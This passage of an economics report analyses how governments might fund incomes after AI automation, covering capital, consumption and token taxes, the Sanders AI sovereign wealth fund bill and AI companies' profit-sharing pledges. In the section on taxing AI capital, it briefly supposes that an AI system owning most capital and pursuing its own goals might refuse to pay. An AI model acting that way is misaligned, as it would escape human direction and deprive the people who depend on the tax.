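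Compounding could also bring poverty back. A family that earns 10% a year on $100,000 of shares and spends $12,000 a year would run out of money in about 19 years. Today the family could find work and start saving again, but in a fully automated economy it might have no way to recover. The same critic recalls that ordinary Russians received shares in state companies after the Soviet Union ended and mostly sold them cheaply, so a few people controlled the companies within a decade. The critic would therefore forbid people to sell their shares of future resources. The ban would do more to prevent poverty than to limit inequality, since some families would still save more of their dividends than others.

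### Why a capital tax would need other countries

To limit inequality itself, Trammell and Patel propose a high tax on capital, with rates that rise with wealth. They would tax large inheritances especially and top up small ones. They expect a tax on inheritances to reduce saving less than other taxes on capital, because people care less about money they leave behind than about money they can spend. They also suggest making it easier for small investors to pool their money, encouraging private firms to sell shares to the public, and requiring the rich to spend a minimum amount each year.

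Owners can avoid a national capital tax by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are and puts all new investment in the other country. At a return of 5%, the investor has twice as much capital in the other country as in the taxing country after around a decade. At 100%, this takes less than a year. Firms that no longer needed skilled workers could also build their factories almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space.

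Other countries have some power over tax havens today. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the US. That threat worked because the US economy is so much larger. Under full automation, a country that attracted capital with low taxes might outgrow all the countries that wanted to punish it. So Trammell and Patel conclude that the tax would need an international agreement, which they admit may be even harder to reach than it is now.

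Albrecht points out that an agreement wouldn't stop owners from saving less. If they built fewer machines because of the tax, workers would have less equipment and earn lower wages. This objection is strongest during the transition, while most people still live on wages. After full automation, workers would have little wage income to lose, but Trammell and Patel expect the tax to slow growth more than it would today, because growth would depend mainly on saving.

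A rich country might still prevent poverty on its own, since a 5% tax would give owners much less reason to leave than a 56% tax. Poor countries would have a harder time. For the past 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, by importing machines and methods that made their workers more productive. But under full automation, a country's income would depend mainly on how much capital it already had. Natural resources would help some countries, but they earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries (about half in South Africa). A government with little capital to tax could not replace its people's wages without money from abroad.

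## Raising public revenue without wages: token taxes and taxes on AI capital

The simplest replacement for lost wages would be a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. If the United States paid $12,000 a year to each of its roughly 340 million people, including children, it would need about $4.1 trillion a year.

### The sum to raise

The federal government took in $5.4 trillion and spent $7.4 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US fiscal 2026 deficit hit $2 trillion as spending topped $7.4 trillion* (2026). Its revenue would have to rise by about three quarters to pay for the basic income without adding to the deficit. Borrowing the money instead would be hard to sustain. Interest on more than $40 trillion of debt already contributes to the deficit, as BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026)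 reports.

*US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (Lawder, 2026) puts the deficit at 6.2% of GDP. That implies a GDP of about $32 trillion, so the basic income would cost 12.7% of GDP.

Taxpayers would get part of this back, because they would receive the payment too. With a flat tax of 12.7% on all income, somebody with the average income would pay $12,000 and receive $12,000. But the payment is below the official US poverty line for a person living alone, and all the payments together would equal only about a quarter of what US employees now earn.

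Growth would make the same payment easier to afford. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* gives a GDP of $36.3 trillion for Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, and the GDP figures for the other scenarios are derived from it. The last row assumes that the "extreme" scenario's growth of about 15% a year continues for five years beyond the period the scenarios cover. Every row assumes the same population.

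| | GDP, trillions | Cost of $12,000 each, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $32 | 12.7% |
| 2030, no AI | $33.5 | 12.2% |
| 2030, modest | $34.1 | 12.0% |
| 2030, substantial | $36.3 | 11.2% |
| 2030, extreme | $44.4 | 9.2% |
| 2035, extreme growth continues | $89 | 4.6% |

Most forecasters don't expect growth anywhere near the rates in the last two rows. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, and the median respondent in every group expected growth of about 2.5% a year. At that rate, the cost would take 28 years to halve.

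The cost also falls as a share of GDP only because the payment stays at $12,000 while GDP grows. Growiec and colleagues warn that a fixed payment would quickly become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. If the payment grew in line with GDP per person, it would always cost 12.7% of GDP.

Meanwhile, existing revenue could shrink. Withheld taxes, most of which employers take out of pay, made up 67% of federal receipts in the first seven months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026*. If total pay fell by half and these taxes fell in proportion, the government would lose another $1.8 trillion a year. Pay doesn't fall that far in any of the three main scenarios to 2030, but it would in the later wage collapses in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

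### Consumption taxes while people still buy most of the output

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future of taxation into two stages. In the first, labour's share of income shrinks but people still consume most of what the economy makes. In the second, autonomous AI systems use much of the output themselves.

Higher tax rates on wages would not solve the problem of the first stage. People work less when they keep less of their pay, so there is a limit to what a wage tax can raise. As a share of output, the most it can raise in Korinek and Lockwood's model is

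$$\frac{L}{1 + \varepsilon L}$$

where $L$ is labour's share of income and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people's working hours respond to after-tax pay. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so that people work about 5% more if their after-tax pay rises by 10%. With a labour share of 60%, wage taxes could raise up to 46% of output. US taxes of all kinds now raise about 25% of GDP. Once labour's share fell below 29%, no wage tax could raise that much, and just reaching it at 29% would take a tax rate of 87.5%.

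Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax consumption, because people pay for it out of profits and rents as well as wages. Suppose an owner has $1 million and can earn 10% by waiting a year. With a 25% sales tax, the money buys goods worth $800,000 today or $880,000 next year. The tax takes a fifth of the owner's buying power, but waiting still earns 10%. A 50% tax on investment returns would cut that return to 5%, so people would save less and firms would build fewer machines.

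The rates would be high. By Korinek and Lockwood's estimate, it would take a 37.5% consumption tax to replace all existing US taxes. Paying for the basic income as well would raise the rate to about 57%. The recipients would also pay this tax, so their $12,000 would buy only what $7,700 buys without it. To give them the full $12,000 of buying power, the rate would have to be about 70%. (These sums assume that consumption before tax stays at two thirds of GDP.)

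At such rates, more people would evade the tax or do things for themselves instead of buying them. Korinek and Lockwood expect these problems to set the limit on taxation once work no longer matters much, and they see a case for reducing the problems by taxing different goods at different rates. If consumption taxes reach their limit and inequality is still high, taxing ordinary returns on capital becomes worthwhile despite the harm to investment.

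Governments could tax one kind of capital income heavily in either stage. Economists call it rent, which is income beyond what the owner needed to make the investment worthwhile. If a company would have built a data centre for an 8% return but earns 20% because it has no competitor, a tax on the extra 12 percentage points wouldn't have stopped it from building. Land, radio spectrum and deposits of rare minerals can earn rents too. But it's hard to tell a rent from a reward for risk. An investor who backed ten AI companies, nine of which failed, may have needed an enormous profit on the tenth to make up for the losses.

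Taxing AI companies' monopoly profits may also raise too little at first to compensate the workers AI displaces. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace and raises the wages of the engineers who build it. When a monopolist starts selling AI, its profits grow more slowly than the displaced workers' losses. The government therefore has to tax the engineers too at first, although a profit tax is enough later on.

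This result is limited because the model assumes that everyone works the same amount however high their taxes are, and that people alone make AI, so nobody earns income from owning chips or data centres. In practice, taxing their owners might fill some of the early gap.

### Why the simplest case gives a 4% tax on AI capital

An AI-run industry might spend all its income on building more data centres and robots, leaving no consumption to tax. This could happen because its few human owners already have everything they want, or because the AI systems pursue goals of their own. In this second stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital itself.

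In the simple case, an AI system owns all the capital, and everyone else lives on the tax. Each year, the AI uses some capital for its own purposes, then the government takes a fraction $\tau$ of the capital, and the rest grows. Choosing $\tau$ is like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest.

A slightly higher tax gives people a larger share every year, starting now. It also leaves less capital to grow, and this loss compounds. After ten years, the capital has been reduced by the same small percentage ten times.

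To compare the two, Korinek and Lockwood assume that a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to people however rich they are, and that people give each year 4% less weight than the year before.

- All these weights together add up to 25. A small rise in the tax is therefore worth $25/\tau$ per unit, because it raises consumption in every year by the same percentage.
- If we multiply each weight by the number of years until then, the total is 600. The same rise therefore costs $600/(1-\tau)$ per unit, because the loss of capital grows with each year that passes.

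The best tax rate is the one at which the gain equals the loss:

$$\frac{25}{\tau} = \frac{600}{1-\tau} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau = \frac{25}{625} = 4\%$$

With any other discount rate, the same steps give a tax equal to that rate. If people cared 2% less about each later year, the tax would be 2%.

The tax is 4% of the whole stock of capital, including what it has just produced, so it can take a large share of profit. If 100 of capital grows to 120 in a year, the tax is 4.8, or 24% of the gain. If it grows only to 105, the tax is 4.2, or 84% of the gain.

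The result doesn't depend on how productive the AI is only because of the first assumption. If extra consumption instead matters much less to people who are already rich, it makes sense to tax more now, because fast growth will make people rich later anyway. With capital growing by 20% a year before tax, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11%.

Existing corporate taxes could be a starting point, since they already apply to legal entities other than people. But companies can deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, which largely exempts the ordinary return on investment. A tax on AI capital would have to include that return.

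A bigger difficulty is that the calculation assumes the AI will pay. A system that owned nearly all the capital and had its own goals might be able to refuse, so the tax depends on AI staying under human direction. If the AI worked for people's benefit from the start, the tax would be unnecessary, and its operators could hand out 4% of its resources each year.

### How a token tax would work

Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies often charge for AI by the token. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage tax on these charges. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the AI company owes the government 10 cents and might pass that cost on to the customer. Small AI companies would be exempt, and the government could wait to introduce the tax until AI profits were very large.

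The country where the customer receives the bill would get the token tax revenue, wherever the data centre is. Cloud companies, which run the models on their computers, would check the amounts and report them to the tax authority. AI companies would have a reason to understate their token counts, and outsiders can't easily catch them because the same sentence can be split into different numbers of tokens and many models also produce reasoning that the customer never sees.

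Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest three methods of checking, each a fallback for the one before:

- The cloud company compares the reported number of tokens with its own records.
- If that fails, the AI company pays for the average number of tokens that its type of model uses. Different languages would need different averages, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Norway has used a similar method against tax evasion.
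- As a last resort, the AI company has to show an independent auditor how the model generated its output.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only the last method would work today. Companies would resist that method most, since it could expose their trade secrets.

### Three problems with taxing tokens

A tax on every token would also apply to AI that firms use to make other things. A builder might pay it on a contract, an architect on a drawing and a bank on a loan application, and all three charges would end up in the price of one house. Firms would also have a reason to choose less efficient methods that used fewer tokens. To avoid this, Korinek and Lockwood would tax only AI services that people buy for their own use, as would Irwin and colleagues.

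That exemption removes much of the reason for the tax. Irwin and colleagues present it as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. But a company that replaced its accountants with AI would be using AI for business and would pay nothing. What remains is a special sales tax on consumer AI. (The automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour has a different purpose, which is to limit the demand lost through layoffs.)

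A token tax would also raise little compared with the cost of the basic income. At a rate of 10%, it would cover that cost only if Americans spent about $41 trillion a year on AI for their own use, which is more than US GDP.

Falling prices are a second problem. If tokens became 90% cheaper and people used five times as many, a percentage tax would raise half as much. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, but a charge that began as 10% of the price would then equal 100% of the new price. Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax is more stable than a tax on computing operations, because a more efficient model produces the same number of tokens with less computing. This is true of a fixed charge, but they propose a percentage charge, which would raise less from those tokens whenever companies passed their savings on to customers.

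The third problem is that people can run AI without buying tokens. When a company or household runs a free model on its own computer, there is no bill to tax and no cloud company that can check its use. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, but neither exists yet. Models sold from abroad are easier to tax if the seller has a local bank account or office. Otherwise, the tax authority would need help from a foreign cloud company, which may have no reason to give it.

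Irwin and colleagues also consider whether the tax would slow the spread of AI or push out users who can barely afford it. They think the economic risks justify some loss of this kind, but nobody has estimated its size, so they call for simulations.

### Comparing the taxes

Growiec and colleagues compare redistributive policies by their effect on inequality, assuming that the government shares the revenue from each tax equally. The table gives their comparison and adds some practical difficulties with the policies.

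| Tax on | In its favour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and robots | The owners of the scarcest input pay | Owners can build elsewhere, or build less |
| AI services, such as tokens | Ownership of AI is very concentrated | Software may earn a shrinking share of income |
| Land | It can't move, and a tax doesn't reduce its supply | It earns little, and is hard to value apart from buildings |
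| Energy | Meters already measure its use | Households pay too, and efficient chips use less |
| Consumption | It doesn't discourage saving | Workers and people living on payments bear part of it |
| Wealth | Rates can rise with the size of the fortune | Assets are hard to value, and owners can move them |

The low rating for token taxes follows from their model of production, in which machines need instructions from people or AI. Once AI can do everything, its owners can copy the software onto every available machine at almost no cost, so instructions are plentiful and machines are scarce. Because machines and instructions are gross complements, nearly all income then goes to whoever owns the machines. Software's share of income falls towards zero, and so does the revenue from taxing software.

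But customers who buy tokens pay for time on the chips as well as for software. If competition drove the price of AI down to the cost of running it, a token tax would become a tax on compute, paid by the people who use it. So the tax that Irwin and colleagues propose might keep its base, contrary to what the model implies. Growiec and colleagues also accept that a token tax could reduce inequality more than a general capital tax in the short run, because fewer people own AI software than own other capital.

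A land tax, which economists have long favoured, would not raise enough by itself to fund the basic income. All natural resources, including land, earn less than 5% of income, so even a 100% tax on those earnings would cover less than half the cost at today's GDP.

Growiec and colleagues prefer capital taxes to consumption taxes because workers bear more of the burden of a consumption tax. In the earlier example, workers earn 40 and spend 38, while owners earn 60 and spend 30. To raise 12, the government could tax consumption at about 18%, in which case workers would pay 6.7 and owners 5.3. With a 20% tax on capital income, owners would pay all 12. If the government then shared the money equally, most of it would go to workers under either tax, but under the consumption tax they would have paid more than half of it.

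This calculation leaves out the harm that capital taxes do to investment, as does the model of Growiec and colleagues, which deliberately leaves people's saving decisions unspecified. Korinek and Lockwood prioritise investment and therefore start with consumption taxes. The two papers disagree mainly about what matters most during the transition, and less about how each tax works. Albrecht's objection that capital taxes lower wages is a reason to prefer consumption taxes and taxes on rents at first, but it becomes a weak one once wages hardly matter.

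An economy where AI does most office work and robots lag behind would fall between these cases. Growiec and colleagues say they found in separate work that it may be best to tax AI instead of ordinary capital once cognitive workers are worse off than manual ones. A tax on ordinary capital, such as vans and workshops, would then hurt the workers who still had jobs, because they need it to do their work.

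Growiec and colleagues also discuss permits, an idea from the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. Governments would limit how many chips and robots companies could build, auction the right to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Permits would be harder to evade than a tax because companies would pay before they built anything. But countries would have to agree on the limits and monitor the places where companies build.

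Growiec and colleagues think shared ownership of capital would be more reliable in the long run than taxing it. A basic income financed by a capital tax could give people the same income as universal basic capital, in which everyone owns income-earning assets. But under the tax, a small group would still own the machines and would have a reason to hide their income, move abroad and lobby for payments that grew more slowly than profits. If people owned the assets directly, their income would rise with profits automatically. Because they could not trade their holdings, ownership would not become concentrated as it did in Russia.

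### Tax competition and countries that own little AI

Like other capital, compute can be located abroad to avoid a national tax. AI companies can serve customers in Greece from a data centre in almost any country, so a Greek tax on data centres might mainly reduce the number of data centres in Greece. The 4% rate derived above doesn't apply here, because the derivation assumes a single economy that capital can't leave.

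AI companies can also avoid ordinary profit taxes without moving any machines, by transferring ownership of their software to a branch in a low-tax country so that the profit appears there. A tax on purchases is harder to avoid because the customer stays in the country that charges it. Growiec and colleagues mention a similar proposal by M. B. Garman for shared capital, which would base a company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in the country.

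The countries that most need such taxes have few data centres and almost none of the leading AI companies, most of which are American or Chinese. They could still tax consumption, land, energy, AI services sold to their residents, and any wealth those residents didn't hide abroad, but they could collect much less from compute or AI companies' profits.

How much revenue they would lose depends on what the foreign companies charge. Suppose a call centre in Argentina pays its staff $3 million a year, and the government taxes both wages and profits at 20%. It collects $600,000 from the wages. The call centre then replaces all its staff with an AI service from the United States:

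- If the service costs $1 million, the call centre's profit rises by $2 million, and the government collects $400,000 of that.
- If the service costs $2.8 million, profit rises by only $200,000, and the government collects $40,000. Most of the former wage bill now goes abroad.

In the second case, Argentina might also want to tax AI that businesses use. A 10% token tax on the service would raise up to $280,000. The usual advice against taxing business inputs is weaker here. It depends on the government being able to tax the resulting income or consumption elsewhere in its own economy, as it normally can, but Argentina can't tax what American shareholders buy in California. However, if the AI company raised its price to cover the tax, the Argentine call centre would bear the cost and might lose customers to competitors in other countries.

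Stronger countries could also stop the tax. When European governments introduced taxes on digital services, which fell largely on American companies, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think groups of countries could resist such pressure, as the European Union did when it passed its privacy and AI laws despite US opposition. A small country acting alone could make few serious threats in return.

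Even without retaliation, these taxes could only redistribute what was left in the country. If many residents lost their wages and much of that money went to foreign AI companies, consumption would shrink, and so would the revenue from taxing it. Owning shares in those companies would bring some of the profits back, but a poor country would first need the money to buy the shares.

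## Public shares in AI companies: the Sanders bill and company pledges

The US government could use tax law to acquire part of the leading American AI companies without buying shares. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill to do this in June 2026. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require large AI companies to put half of their shares into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public spending or dividends to citizens. Alaska and Norway built such funds from oil revenue.

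### How the bill would work

The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling models that took at least $10^{25}$ calculations to train. So chip makers and data-centre operators, along with companies like OpenAI, would owe the tax, but a bank that used AI to replace its staff would not.

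Companies would pay the tax in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 and give them to the government. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The company would also owe the government one new share for every share it issued later, including shares given to employees, though Sanders describes the tax as one-time. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%.

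A company with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business as a new company, which no company outside AI could own. Google, for example, would have to turn its AI work into a separate company that it didn't own.

Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would choose them from lists that congressional leaders submit, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

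The commission would vote the fund's shares and elect as many directors to each company's board as those shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the company's profits. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders said the commissioners could work to stop decisions that might cause widespread job losses. With exactly half the votes, they could block anything that needed a majority of shareholder votes, but they would need another shareholder's support to pass anything. Founders couldn't get around this with shares that carry extra votes, because the fund would receive half of every class of share.

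Each year, the bill would authorise spending 5% of the fund's average market value, minus its running costs, on cash payments, health care, education, housing and similar purposes. Congress would still have to pass another law to release the money.

BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no sponsor besides Sanders and no action since 18 June 2026, when the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

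President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes. In June, Trump told reporters of plans to meet AI companies about an arrangement in which the public "essentially becomes a partner". Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) called the bill a "supercharged version" of what Trump's officials were already discussing. Trump had ordered work on a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, without mentioning AI. But Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The administration has taken stakes in individual companies instead. In May 2026 it announced $2 billion of investments in nine quantum-computing companies, according to Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control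 the Major AI Firms?*

### A thousand dollars a year

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right if all the money goes to cash payments. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 a person. (Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026) has the wrong period in its headline.)

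A typical full-time US worker earns roughly $1,200 a week, so the payment would be less than a week's pay. A family of four would get about $4,100 a year, which would help a household without savings but wouldn't come close to supporting it.

The payment is about a twelfth of the $12,000 basic income costed above. To pay that income, the fund would have to be worth $82 trillion and the companies $164 trillion, about four times the value of all the shares US households own today.

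Sanders' office expects the payments to grow if AI companies do. The fund would be a form of insurance, because its shares should do well if AI profitably replaces workers. But the insurance could fail if competition drove down the price of AI. Customers would then keep most of the gain, and office workers might lose their jobs while AI companies earned little.

The office also argues that if share prices fell, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would have paid nothing for its shares. But if the share price halved, the payments would halve too, and people who relied on them would lose income.

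### Where the cash would come from

Sanders says the money would come from the companies' dividends. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares, but the bill only bars payments that would require a sale. The commission might be able to sell shares for other reasons, but Congress couldn't rely on sales to fund the payments.

A 5% payout from dividends is difficult even for profitable companies. If a company's shares are worth more than 20 times its yearly profit, that profit can't cover a payout of 5% of their value, even if the company reinvests nothing. Investors often pay more than 20 times yearly profit for fast-growing companies because they expect much higher profits later.

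Anthropic is a good test because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It was worth $1.3 trillion after the first day of trading (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives about $1.75 trillion, probably because it counts shares the company has yet to issue. A 5% dividend on the lower figure would cost $65 billion a year.

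Sanders acknowledged in June that many AI firms weren't profitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers Anthropic profitable because it took in more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026. The difference was $3.9 billion, or about $8 billion at a yearly rate. Paying all of it out would have covered only an eighth of the 5% dividend and left none of it for the roughly $800 billion of computing power Anthropic has committed to buy.

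Other shareholders would receive dividends too, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion to give the public $350 billion. That $700 billion is more than Citadel Securities' estimate of all AI investment in 2026. Some chip makers earn large profits, so the fund would probably have some income from the start, but $1,000 a person looks unaffordable for now.

Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, considers three ways for the government to raise money from companies that pay no dividends. It could use a "golden share", a special share with control rights, to force them to pay dividends. It could collect more shares every year, but this might eventually leave private shareholders with almost nothing. Or it could sell some of its shares, but this would shrink its stake and might eventually leave it with no revenue.

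Selling may be less of a problem than Avi-Yonah suggests. Suppose the fund sells 5% of its shares each year and share prices rise by 8% a year. After 20 years its stake has fallen from 50% to 18%, but the remaining shares are worth $11.7 trillion, up from $7 trillion. The payments could continue and even grow. But the public's influence over the companies and its share of their profits would shrink, and both matter more as wages fall.

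### A penalty on selling new shares

The rule about later share issues could harm investment more than the initial tax. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the tax, split equally between the fund and private owners. It raises $10 billion from new investors to build a data centre, so it is now worth $110 billion. Under the rule, the fund still owns half, or $55 billion, and the new investors own $10 billion. That leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion, which is $5 billion less than they had before the company raised the money.

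The investors would break even only if their $10 billion added $20 billion to the company's value. A data centre worth $15 billion would benefit the country but lose them money. If the company used its own profits or a loan instead, the fund would bear half the cost and receive half the gain, so any data centre worth more than it cost would benefit both the fund and the other shareholders. The bill would therefore push AI companies towards borrowing. Mature companies might cope, but young companies that can't easily borrow would find it harder to grow.

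The initial tax would not undo investments companies have already made. But people investing in new AI companies would know that the government would take half of any company that passed $200 million in sales. They might also fear that a later Congress would take more.

### Legal and political objections

Reason describes the tax as the seizure of property. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, but not when it taxes them, so the outcome of a court case would probably depend on whether taking half a company counts as a tax. Even if judges considered it a tax, they might treat it as a direct tax on property, which Congress has to divide among the states by population. Sanders calls it an excise, a type of tax that Congress doesn't have to divide this way.

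Supporters argue that the public has already contributed to these companies. The bill draws on work by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, two legal scholars who propose repaying the public for data that AI companies took from the internet. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues that the models would be worthless without this data. This is a reason for some compensation, but not for setting it at half of a company or giving all of it to Americans when people in other countries wrote much of the text.

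Avi-Yonah also cites the economist Dean Baker, who would replace the corporate tax with shares. At the current rate, the government receives 21% of corporate profits, much like a partner with a 21% stake. But Sanders would keep the tax and take shares as well. Of $100 in profit, the government would take $21 in tax and own half of the remaining $79, leaving $39.50 for private owners.

DeHaven objects that the government can't neutrally regulate companies it partly owns, since it also buys from them, taxes them and can prosecute them. Avi-Yonah adds that voters might blame the government if one of its companies caused serious harm. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a fund created by Congress would be more transparent and accountable than the Trump administration's investments, and would have rules on conflicts of interest. Under the bill, for example, commissioners could not own AI shares,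 and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. These rules address commissioners' private interests but not the government's own interest in higher share prices.

American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, worries about its effect on competition. US law generally forbids one person to be a director of two competing companies, and the fund would have directors with the same goals at all the main AI companies. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this. The objection is reasonable, but a common owner could have one advantage. If every company feared that slowing down for safety would let a rival win, directors with the same goals could ask all of them to slow down, though the ban on coordination might prevent this.

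Some analysts quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad. Moving a data centre would not help them, because the fund would own part of the company wherever its machines were, which is an advantage over a tax on compute. A company that reorganised as a foreign one would usually still owe the tax if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it still did significant business there. But founders could avoid the tax by starting their company abroad, because these rules would not apply to it.

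### What companies have offered

Companies could also share their gains without a law. The table compares the Sanders fund with four other proposals and pledges.

| | Who is in control | Who may receive money | What is enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders fund | The commission votes the shares, Congress decides on payments | People in the United States | The transfer of shares, if the bill passes |
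| Windfall Clause | The company and the distributor it chooses | People worldwide | A contract, if a company signs one |
| OpenAI's proposed wealth fund | Undecided | Citizens | Nothing yet |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's board | Charitable causes | Charity law, through state attorneys general |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic | Nonprofits or groups that Anthropic selects | Very little by recipients |

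The oldest of these is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in 2020. A company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became very large relative to the world economy. In the researchers' example, it would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%.

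With world output at $120 trillion, a company that earned $200 billion would owe $0.8 billion. One that earned $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion, or 8.5% of its profit, about $21 for each person in the world. The clause costs a company almost nothing when it signs, which is meant to make signing easier, but no leading AI company is known to have signed one. A company could also keep its reported profit low by spending heavily on research or moving income to an affiliate. Shares are less exposed to this problem because their price reflects the profits investors expect later.

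In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and could distribute the returns to citizens. OpenAI has not promised the fund any shares. The paper left open where the money would come from, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The fund would be less risky than Sanders' because it would still earn money if the companies using AI profited more than those selling it.

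The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, already owns a stake in the company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Later sales of new shares may have reduced this percentage. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in areas including medical research and AI's effects on jobs. The $1 billion minimum is less than 1% of the stake's 2025 value, and the public has no right to a payment.

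Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading. It committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic hadn't disclosed when it announced the fund.

At the prices after the first day of trading, 5% of Anthropic was worth between $65 billion and $88 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that value each year to everybody in the United States, each person would receive $10 to $13 a year. If the same payout went only to a million displaced workers, each would receive between $3,200 and $4,400 a year.

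How far the stake could grow depends on how Anthropic counts the 50% rises. Suppose the company's value reaches ten times the baseline and the board adds the full amount after every rise. If each rise is 50% of the baseline, there are 18 rises and the fund ends up with 41% of the shares. If each is 50% of the value at the previous rise, there are five and the fund ends up with 15%. The fund could stay at 5%, because the board can choose not to add shares.

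The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. It has no named recipients or payment schedule, though Anthropic mentions workers who lose out to AI as possible recipients. Anthropic also says that none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying. According to EconoTimes, the Associated Press reported that such a company has to disclose less than a charitable foundation.

Besides the fund, Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees pledge. Together, the fund and these pledges cover about 20% of Anthropic's shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The donors will decide where most of this money goes.

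Anthropic's voting rules matter because the fund will be accountable to its owner. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that generally elects the majority of the board and whose members have no financial interest in the company. The founders together hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. They could therefore approve the fund by themselves if stockholders voted on it after the company went public.

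Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. But in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over this duty, which excludes a displaced worker without one. Experts in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. The pledges could still do a lot of good if the people in charge keep them, but a household couldn't safely budget around them.

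### How much control citizens would have

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control over capital they give citizens. From least to most, these are:

- Philanthropy, in which the owners of capital decide whether to give and to whom. The Anthropic fund and the OpenAI Foundation are of this type.
- Universal basic income, in which citizens control capital only by electing politicians who tax and regulate companies.
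- Sovereign wealth funds, in which the state also votes as a shareholder and receives dividends wherever a company moves. The Sanders fund belongs here.
- Universal basic capital, in which people receive the dividends directly and can vote their own shares.
- Universal basic capital with kill switches, devices that let people direct, shut down or even destroy the machines they own.

Control matters because a basic income depends on the state continuing to pay people whose work it no longer needs. Trammell and Ho note that workers could once win political rights by going on strike. People with kill switches could exert similar pressure by turning off their machines, though Trammell and Ho warn that doing this badly would carry immense risks. They also think the worry that the state would stop paying may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people who don't work, especially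 the elderly.

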